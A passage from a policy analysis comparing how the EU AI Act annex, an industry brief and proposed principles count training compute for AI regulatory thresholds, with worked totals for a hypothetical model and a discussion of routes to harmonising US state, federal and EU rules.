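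The other four principles cover estimates, reports and thresholds. Developers could use reasonable estimates where exact figures aren't available, for example when they buy outputs from another company's closed model. They could base such an estimate partly on the price they paid. At the rental prices Clark used, $1 million buys about 1.4 × 10^24 operations, but producing $1 million worth of outputs would probably take fewer because the price also covers the seller's profit and other costs. The developer would explain its estimates and exemptions in an itemised report.

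Casper and colleagues also want separate thresholds for cost and compute, with either one enough to trigger a law. New York's original RAISE Act instead required a model to exceed both. The argument for separate thresholds is that developers can exchange one resource for the other: machine-written data takes a lot of compute but costs little, while human-written data is expensive but takes no compute. However, the paper's definition of development leaves out human labour, so the wages of a developer's own writers might not count towards the cost, though payments to a data supplier presumably would.

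The final principle is to update thresholds and counting standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months. Erben and colleagues also suggest reviewing the EU's threshold twice a year. Frequent changes to a counting rule would be harder on developers than frequent reviews, because a large model can take longer than three months to train.

### Comparing them with the EU's annex

The European Commission wrote its annex to explain one law, but other jurisdictions could use most of it as a general method. The annex's rules match the industry's brief on precision, recomputation and most discarded work, and match Casper and colleagues' proposal on private synthetic data.

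| Item | Industry brief, 2024 | Seven principles, 2025 | EU annex, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | Makes no difference | Not addressed | Makes no difference |
| Post-training | Apparently counts | Counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data | Not addressed | Counts | Counts, including discarded samples |
| Public synthetic data | Not addressed | Left out if free from others | Left out |
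| Another firm's open weights | Not addressed | Left out | Count |
| Training a teacher model | Not addressed | Counts | Left out |
| Training a reward model | Not addressed | Counts by implication | Left out |
| Recomputation | Left out | Counts by implication | Left out |
| Discarded branches | Left out | Count | Left out if they only teach people lessons |
| Capability tests | Not addressed | Count | Left out |
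| Training only to reduce risks | Not addressed | Left out, with a justification | Counts if it updates parameters |
| Permitted error | Omissions of less than 5% | Reasonable estimates, no figure | 30% of the reported total |
| Records | Not addressed | Itemised report | Method, assumptions and uncertainty |
| Versions of one model | Report the best in a fixed period | Not settled | One model throughout its lifecycle |

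The Commission's annex and the principles of Casper and colleagues treat open resources differently. If a developer generates training data and publishes it, the annex apparently lets the developer leave out the compute used to generate it, while the principles would include that compute because the developer used it. For reused weights, the annex counts more compute than the principles do. In the earlier example, an unrelated firm added 3.0 × 10^25 operations to the hypothetical model. The firm would count only those operations under the principles, but 1.35 × 10^26 under the annex's rule on reused weights.

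Casper and colleagues recognise that small changes to a very capable open model can matter. They mention one way to handle this, the separate threshold for further training in California's vetoed SB 1047, but make no recommendation.

Erben and colleagues made a fourth proposal, which builds on the industry's brief. They would count computation tailored to the model's current state, but not computation that produces reusable synthetic data. A teacher model's forward passes would therefore count when they produce scores tied to the student's training, but not when they generate an ordinary dataset.

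Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor activities that together make up less than 20% of the total. That is a large omission under a fixed threshold, because a model that took 1.25 × 10^26 operations could appear to have taken only 1.0 × 10^26. In the invented model, private synthetic data is 19% of the EU total, so the developer could have left it untracked even if the rule otherwise included it. Erben and colleagues argue that errors of this size are tolerable because compute thresholds are usually a factor of ten apart. They would also let a regulator ask for the missing figures.

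### Why industry wanted synthetic data left out

The industry's brief and the EU's annex differ most on synthetic data. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to remove the compute used to generate synthetic data from the count before finalising the guidelines. It argued that developers rarely use an entire generated dataset, so the compute spent generating it has no direct connection to the data in the final mixture. It also said developers can't isolate the compute behind the portion they do use.

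The Commission's final rule avoids much of this problem because it counts the whole batch, including discarded samples. A developer can record the generation job's compute when the job runs and doesn't have to trace each sample. The submission itself notes that developers already have to track training compute to work out their energy use. Its objection is stronger for old datasets, data bought from other companies and datasets used for several models.

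Under Casper and colleagues' principles, a developer wouldn't need to decide which work counts as synthetic data generation, because all the compute it used on the model would count.

### The invented model under each method

The hypothetical model used 6.0 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2.5 × 10^25 for post-training, and its teacher model used another 2.0 × 10^25 to generate private training data.

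| Method and reading | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Industry brief, synthetic data left out | 8.5 × 10^25 | No |
| Industry brief, synthetic data included | 1.05 × 10^26 | Yes |
| EU annex | 1.05 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Seven principles, teacher is another firm's open model | 1.57 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Seven principles, developer trained the teacher | 3.07 × 10^26 | Yes |

The lowest total depends on how one reads the Frontier Model Forum's industry brief on post-training and synthetic data. The brief doesn't explicitly include post-training, but it refers to several post-trained versions of one model each exceeding a threshold, and each version can have its own total only if post-training counts. The brief doesn't mention synthetic data, which suggests leaving it out, but its reasoning supports counting it. The Forum excludes recomputation because it adds no capability, and discarded branches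 because their information isn't in the final model. Neither reason applies to synthetic text that the model learned from. By the same reasoning, though, a developer might count only the samples it kept, which would give a lower total than the EU's rule whenever the developer discards some.

The highest total includes the teacher's training, recomputation, discarded runs and the reward model. It could be higher, because the principles would also include capability tests, for which the invented model has no figure. Casper and colleagues call basic research a grey area. Requiring developers to include a share of it could greatly raise the total, since Denain and Wu found that other research cost several times as much as final training at the three companies they studied.

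Some of the post-training might qualify for the exemption for work that only reduces risks. If a fifth of it did, the total of 3.07 × 10^26 operations would fall by 5 × 10^24, or less than 2%. The same exemption would matter more in a narrow count, reducing it by about 6%, from 8.5 × 10^25 to 8.0 × 10^25.

The totals also show that lawmakers have to choose the counting method and the threshold together. For a model with these proportions, a broad count of 10^26 corresponds to a narrow count of about 2.8 × 10^25. A state that adopted the principles and kept its threshold at 10^26 would cover much smaller models than before. Casper and colleagues take no position on where the threshold should be.

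### Capability or spending?

The methods in the industry's brief and the EU's annex are both meant to count the operations that make a model capable. Casper and colleagues instead count the compute the developer used. They argue that exempting any activity gives developers a reason to move work into it or relabel other work as part of it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* raises a similar concern that developers could avoid a threshold through distillation, through fine-tuning or by dividing their training.

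An unweighted sum counts every operation equally, even though some add more capability than others. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 10% to 71%, using one-fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. Measuring capability would require giving some operations more weight than others, but Epoch AI also argues that nobody understands the different kinds of training, or how they interact, well enough to set reliable weights.

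Counting all the compute used to develop a model avoids this problem but includes operations that did not contribute to the finished model. A developer that tried ten designs and chose the best would have a higher total than one whose first design succeeded, even if the finished models were identical. This method also requires a boundary between work on one model and general research, and developers would have some freedom to choose it.

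**Recomputation.** Suppose two developers train the same model on the same data, but one has chips with plenty of memory and the other has to repeat every forward pass. Counting the repeated work gives a pre-training total of 6.0 × 10^25 operations for the first developer and 8.0 × 10^25 for the second. The capability approach gives the more sensible result because it leaves out the repeated work, which makes up for limited chip memory and doesn't change the model.

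The concern that excluding recomputation would create a loophole is fairly weak. Moving operations into recomputation doesn't produce a better model. It can help a developer fit a larger model onto its chips, but the larger model's extra parameters increase the rest of the count. A developer could still label other work as recomputation, but a regulator could question any claim well above the compute needed for one extra forward pass. The best argument for including recomputation is convenience, since a developer could then take the total more directly from its hardware records.

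Distillation is harder for the capability approach to handle, because a student model that learns from a stronger teacher can become more capable than its own training compute would suggest. Epoch AI observes that frontier developers increasingly use the technique and gives the example of Meta, which distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. If the aim is to count what makes a model capable, leaving out all of the teacher's training compute is hard to justify in principle.

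Including all of the teacher's training compute can be just as misleading. In the earlier example of a model with 100 billion parameters, it would make the EU total nearly 80 times as high and put the student well over the American threshold, even though the student might be far less capable than its teacher. Every other student of the same teacher would exceed the threshold too.

Financial accountants normally spread the cost of a machine over the goods it helps to make. None of the published methods spreads a teacher's compute over its students in this way. If the invented teacher's 1.5 × 10^26 operations were shared equally among five students, each student would get 3.0 × 10^25, and the invented model's EU total would rise to 1.35 × 10^26. With ten students, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26. But the developer may not know how many students there will be, and a model's total would fall each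 time the teacher trained another student.

A separate rule for distilled models seems better than expressing the teacher's contribution in operations. New York's original law, for example, covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute cost more than $5 million. Such a rule avoids counting the teacher's operations repeatedly, and lawmakers can set the minimum high enough to exclude small models.

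The capability approach works better for recomputation and for experiments that only inform people. The case for counting all compute used is strongest for private data, where an exemption would let a developer gain capability without increasing its compute total. The EU's annex comes fairly close to this combination, although its exclusion of reward models is harder to defend. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

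### Reporting the parts as well as the total

If developers listed the operations for each activity separately, each regulator could add up the ones its own law counts, and choosing one definition would matter less.

Casper and colleagues describe a report in which the developer would explain its method and justify each estimate and exemption, including any open resources or risk-reduction work left out of the count. They suggest that regulators or standards bodies publish a template and guidance on estimation methods and acceptable errors, but don't provide a template themselves.

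Erben and colleagues list the technical records that a provider should keep:

- the chips allocated to each phase of training
- the utilisation rates
- the method and assumptions behind the estimate
- how long training took
- the number of parameters and how many are active for each token

These two proposals would work well together, because a regulator could use the technical records to check the arithmetic for the activities a developer included and the list of exemptions to see what it left out. The EU's documentation rule is less demanding, because the annex doesn't require a separate figure for each activity.

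CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues more broadly for a shared standard by comparing compute with money. Common accounting rules let companies combine records from several banks and let investors compare companies. CSET argues that audits are difficult without similar rules for compute. The comparison fits well when a developer trains a model in several companies' data centres, because the developer has to combine records that may measure utilisation differently.

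The related US standards work that the Frontier Model Forum has commented on covers subjects other than compute counting. In September 2025, the Forum responded to an outline from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for a draft standard on testing and evaluating AI systems. In March 2026, it answered questions from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation about the security of AI agents. A testing standard could require developers to document how they trained a model, but it would not need to define which operations count toward training compute.

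## How could jurisdictions come to share one method?

Governments could harmonize their training-compute rules to three different degrees. With *identical totals*, every jurisdiction uses the same counting rule, so a model has the same compute total everywhere. With *convertible totals*, developers split their compute into the same categories, such as pre-training, post-training and private synthetic data, and each jurisdiction adds up the categories its own law counts. With *mutual acceptance*, jurisdictions keep their own methods and accept each other's filings.

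| Degree | What jurisdictions must agree on | Works with different thresholds? | Works with different counting rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical totals | What to count and how to estimate it | Yes | No |
| Convertible totals | Where each line begins and ends, and how to estimate it | Yes | Yes |
| Mutual acceptance | That the other side's filing is good enough | Mostly from the lower threshold to the higher | Yes |

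The EU and California could count training compute the same way and keep their separate thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26. But a jurisdiction that adopts another's counting rule changes which models its own threshold covers. If California adopted the EU's list, it would have to raise its threshold to 1.24 × 10^26 to keep the same coverage for models with the invented model's proportions. That threshold would still be wrong for models with more or less synthetic data.

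Convertible totals avoid this problem because nobody has to change what they count. But the line items need precise boundaries. One developer might record the attempts its model makes during reinforcement learning as post-training and another as synthetic data, which would change the narrow Californian total but not the EU total.

Mutual acceptance of notices would work mainly in one direction. At a steady rate, the 72-day run to 10^26 operations in Clark's example passes 10^25 after about a week, and the EU's notification period can start before the run does. California could accept a notice sent to the EU, but the EU would need notice before California's was due. Mutual acceptance would also give developers a reason to file wherever the count was most favourable.

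### What has already converged

California and New York have come to share text without any formal agreement. Cooley describes New York's amended definition as "lifted nearly verbatim" from California's. New York also replaced its test for large developers with California's revenue figure of $500 million. The earlier test was compute spending above $100 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

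New York and Illinois copied California's wording, which doesn't address synthetic data, so the same text could still lead to different compute totals. The convergence may also not last. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report in *Beyond FLOPs* that an Arizona bill uses the cost and distillation tests that New York dropped.

Some state laws already provide for developers to meet a requirement by complying with another law. California can recognise federal incident-reporting rules as an alternative to its own, and Illinois must issue guidance on federal laws that can substitute for its requirements. But these clauses concern the duties of developers the law already covers. They don't help a developer determine whether it has crossed 10^26 operations, and they don't extend to EU filings.

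CSIS found a similar pattern when it compared nine state, European and industry frameworks. They largely agree that developers should publish a safety framework and assess and reduce risks, but they disagree about which models to cover. Governments have therefore converged most on questions that don't depend on counting training compute.

### The legal routes

| Route | Who would act | Step needed | Legal force |
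|---|---|---|---|
| Revised guidelines | European Commission | Amend the annex on training compute | Not binding, but the Commission bases enforcement on it |
| EU rules on documenting compute (Article 53) | European Commission | Adopt a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block | Binding for technical documentation |
| Harmonised standard (Article 40) | CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies | Write a standard at the Commission's request | Voluntary |
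| Common specification (Article 41) | European Commission, with a committee of member states | Adopt an implementing act after a requested standard fails | Providers may justify an equivalent method |
| State regulation | New York's Department of Financial Services | Issue a rule | Binding in New York |
| State amendment | A state legislature | Pass a bill | Binding in that state |
| Federal standard | NIST, then a state or Congress | Write a standard and refer to it in law | Voluntary until a law refers to it |
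| Federal preemption | Congress | Pass a law that displaces state rules | Binding nationwide |
| International agreement | Governments in the G7, G20 or UN | Agree on a method and adopt it at home | Depends on the domestic law |

**Harmonised standards.** A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. For general-purpose models, Article 40 of the AI Act limits this presumption to the duties in Sections 2 and 3 of Chapter V. The 10^25 threshold is in Section 1, in Article 51. A provider could therefore count compute exactly as a standard prescribed and still have no presumption that its model was below the threshold. A standard could help with the compute figure in the provider's technical documentation, since that duty is in Section 2.

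Standards also take a long time to develop. In *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission was delaying standards for general-purpose models while it tested its voluntary code of practice. He warned that companies might lack legal certainty until at least 2030.

The standards bodies have struggled with the rest of the AI Act too. In 2024, the Joint Research Centre reported that their work was going more slowly than participants had expected and that they often had difficulty reaching consensus. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026), the quality management standard was adopted on 12 July 2026, nearly two years after the Act entered into force. The Commission still has to review such standards before it can give them legal effect.

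Under Article 41, the Commission can write its own common specifications, but they have the same limited scope as harmonised standards. It can do so only after it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate. For general-purpose models, that process had barely begun.

The European Commission could amend the annex to its guidelines to settle how to treat merged models, or small models cut out of large ones, without waiting for anyone else. It could also refer to an outside counting method if a good one existed. In 2025, the Commission published the guidelines 87 days after it opened the consultation on them. Amending the annex could take less time, since the Commission would be correcting an existing text.

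**EU rules on documentation.** The Commission's power over documentation is less obvious but may be the most useful. Annex XI requires providers to document the computing resources they used for training, for example as a number of floating-point operations. Under Article 53, the Commission can adopt binding rules on how to measure and calculate this figure, so that the documentation is "comparable and verifiable". That aim is close to making totals convertible, and the rules could require a separate figure for each line.

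Such rules wouldn't directly change the meaning of "cumulative amount of computation" in the threshold. But a provider that reported one figure in its documentation would have trouble defending a lower one when arguing that its model isn't covered.

The main gap is open models, which Article 53 exempts from this documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk. The developer of an open model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations therefore wouldn't have to produce the breakdown, even though firms that build on open models are among those that need it most. The Commission can amend the list of required documents by delegated act, but it can't change the exemption that way.

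### What the states could do themselves

New York could probably move fastest, because its financial regulator can make rules. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the regulator has led on cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI. A regulation listing which types of compute to count would bind only developers covered by New York's law, but courts elsewhere might find it persuasive because the statutes share wording.

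California would need to amend its law to adopt a shared method. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates so that the law's definitions reflect "widely accepted national and international standards" (quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Under the AI Act, those who write European standards should similarly take existing international ones into account. Both jurisdictions could therefore adopt an international counting standard, but no standards body appears to have published one.

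A federal standard could fill that gap without a federal AI law. NIST, part of the Commerce Department, could publish a method that New York could cite in a regulation and California's legislature could cite in a statute. The Commission could cite the same document in its guidelines, so neither side would have to adopt the other's law.

State lawmakers would have to choose between referring to a fixed edition of the method and to whichever edition is current. A fixed edition goes out of date as training techniques change. Referring to the current edition avoids this, but it lets a federal agency change the effect of state law, which some state courts treat as an improper transfer of legislative power. A fixed edition with a regular review seems safer, especially since California already has an annual review.

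### What federal preemption would change

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reporting. Most of the duties that depend on the states' compute counts fall in these areas.

The bill would unify the American rules, but the gain would be modest for now because the three states already use nearly the same wording. It would mainly prevent future differences, such as an Arizona law with a distillation test. It would not narrow the gap with Europe, where the hypothetical model's total would still be 24% higher than under the narrow American reading.

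Preemption would also leave the American ambiguity in place, because the bill's sentence on counting compute doesn't mention synthetic data either. The ambiguity could then matter more, because the bill's duties begin at 10^26 operations, but its limits on state law protect any company that trains or owns an AI model, however little compute it uses.

Suppose a federal court decided that synthetic data doesn't count. The invented model would then fall below the federal threshold, and its developer would have no duties under the bill for that model. The bill would also prevent states from using a broader count or a lower threshold to cover the model, as they can under today's law.

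The preemption clause is also ambiguous. "New" obligations could mean any that go beyond federal law, or only those that states create after the bill passes. On the second reading, California's existing duties would survive, along with its method of counting training compute.

California's whistleblower protection might survive on either reading, because it isn't clearly a rule about developer disclosures, audits or incident reports. If it does, an employee's lawsuit could still depend on how California counts operations.

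Congress could resolve most of this with one paragraph of legislation that either lists what to count or directs the Commerce Department to do so. A single federal text would then be an improvement, because one agency could answer questions that three states now leave open.

The executive branch is also trying to displace state laws through the courts. According to CSIS, a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws and raised the possibility of restricting federal funds to some states. A successful lawsuit against California's act would remove the state's counting rule without replacing it with a federal one.

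The prospects for legislation are uncertain. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the June draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Democrats have since won both chambers of Congress and may want different terms.

### International talks

The EU has renewed its push for a global AI agreement since the American midterm elections. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the EU has failed to win over President Trump and hopes his weaker position will help. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees an opening with Congress but expects talks to take time. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, is pursuing the subject through the G7, G20 and UN.

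Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several non-profits, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to support the board. They also asked the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about their compute use. Nothing in Uuk's account suggests that any of these talks has addressed how to count compute.

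Governments may find it easier to agree on how to measure training compute than on where to set a threshold. Countries use common methods to report their greenhouse gas emissions by gas and by sector, although their targets differ. An AI agreement could likewise specify the items in a compute report and let each government choose its own threshold. The agreement wouldn't change the meaning of SB 53 or the AI Act until the responsible legislature or agency acted on it.

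Relations between Brussels and Washington make a broad agreement unlikely soon. Stan reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents and can now restrict a model's access to the European market. According to CSIS, Washington's June export controls on Mythos and Fable blocked access for people who aren't US citizens. Washington may see adopting the EU's list as a concession, because the EU's compute count can help determine whether an American company faces European obligations and fines.

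Cooperation between technical agencies looks more realistic than a treaty. The EU's AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation could publish a shared reporting template without one. Developers could use it voluntarily, and regulators would learn whether its entries work before anyone wrote them into law.

### What stands in the way

The thresholds serve different purposes. The EU presumes that a model above its threshold matches the most advanced models, which is a reason to count anything that adds capability. California's legislature wanted to address catastrophic risks without burdening smaller companies, so it has reason to count only what developers can predict and afford to track. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn add that neither side has explained why it chose its number, so negotiators can't easily tell what a common rule should preserve. These problems make it much harder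 to agree on a method that gives identical totals, but only slightly harder to agree on a way to convert one total into the other.

Publishing a breakdown of training compute would expose trade secrets, such as how much compute a developer uses for reinforcement learning or synthetic data. A single total reveals little about how a developer trains its models. Information that providers give the Commission under Article 53 is confidential. The FRONTIER Act would let developers remove trade secrets from published reports, as long as they sent the full version to the government.

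Those protections make confidential filing workable, but they also make it harder for one regulator to pass a filing to another. A developer could avoid this problem by sending the same breakdown directly to each regulator. The public would then learn only which models are covered, so outside researchers still could not check the totals.

Rapid technical change is a harder problem. Reinforcement learning grew so quickly after 2024 that a standard drafted early that year would soon have been out of date. A general test with a list of examples, like the one in the EU's annex, can cover new methods better than a fixed list. But it gives developers less certainty, so an agency has to update the examples often. No agency in California or Illinois clearly has the power to do this.

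### Is compute still worth counting?

Some critics would drop compute thresholds instead of harmonizing them. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers at Cravath, argue that distillation and more efficient designs let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a threshold will miss some risky models and cover some harmless ones.

One of their examples is Griffin, a Google DeepMind model that performed about as well as comparable models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. If the same reduction were possible for a frontier model of unchanged size, a developer could replace 10^26 operations with about 1.7 × 10^25. That difference is larger than the gap between the totals from any two counting methods for the invented model. However, Griffin was a research model, and its reduction may not carry over to frontier models.

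Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds, but they also provide further evidence for the critics. They cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. They still recommend counting only pre-training, because scaling laws relate performance to pre-training compute and not to the cumulative total. Their method therefore leaves out much of what makes a current model capable, but including later training would make the count less well supported by evidence.

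The critics are right that compute predicts capability less well than it used to. That is a reason to lower thresholds, update them regularly and find ways to cover models that fall below them. It is a reason to abolish the threshold only if something else can serve the same purpose.

A law could cover any model that passes certain capability tests, such as finding serious software flaws without help. This would track risk more directly than counting compute does. The AI Act already lets the Commission classify models by their capabilities and add benchmarks by delegated act. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and CSIS's account of these agreements mentions no compute threshold.

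But someone has to decide which models to test. Heim and Koessler accept that capability tests indicate risk better than compute does, but argue that the tests are too difficult and come too late to be a first filter. The five companies are easy to identify because they are already well known. Selecting only well-known companies would miss a new developer until its model attracted attention.

Capability tests would also need harmonizing, and that looks much harder than agreeing on whether to count synthetic data. Governments would have to agree on the questions, the passing score, the tools a model may use and how hard testers should try to bring out its abilities.

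Instead of counting compute, a law could cover every developer above a set level of revenue or spending. Accountants already audit much of this information, and nobody would have to assign each operation to a model. This seems better than a compute count for duties that apply to a whole company, such as publishing a safety framework. It works less well for duties tied to one model, because a large developer may release dozens of models and only a few may need close attention. It would also miss a small company that distilled a powerful model cheaply.

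The FRONTIER Act partly addresses distillation without counting compute. A government emergency order against a dangerous model would normally also cover later models trained largely on that model's outputs or weights. A similar rule could trigger ordinary duties, but developers often can't trace where their training data came from.

**Rules based on use.** Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also point to Colorado's law, which covers AI systems that help make important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. This approach suits harms such as discrimination, but not a model that could help someone build a weapon, because the developer has to take precautions before anyone uses the model that way.

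Developers would still need a simple test that they can apply before training under any of these alternatives. Even Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn accept that the law needs clear lines and that a complicated qualitative test would create too much uncertainty. Compute is still the most convenient first filter, provided that regulators can also apply the rules to models below the threshold, as they can in the EU.

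A filter that developers can interpret in several ways loses part of that advantage. The most cautious companies take on duties that their competitors avoid by counting less compute. Such a filter is arguably worse than none, because it gives the false impression that the law covers every powerful model.

That argument is overstated for the largest models, which exceed the threshold on any plausible count. It is more persuasive for models near the threshold, and most persuasive if Congress blocks state rules for every model below an unclear federal threshold.

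Heim and Koessler doubted that measurement details mattered much, since the compute used for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the 24% gap between the EU total and the narrow Californian total for the invented model equals about eight weeks of growth, and the 3.6-fold gap between the broadest and narrowest proposed methods equals about eleven months. This was a good argument when frontier models seemed likely to far exceed both thresholds. It is weaker after Kaplan's disclosure about this year's Claude models, because the counting method can still affect whether a model near a threshold exceeds it.
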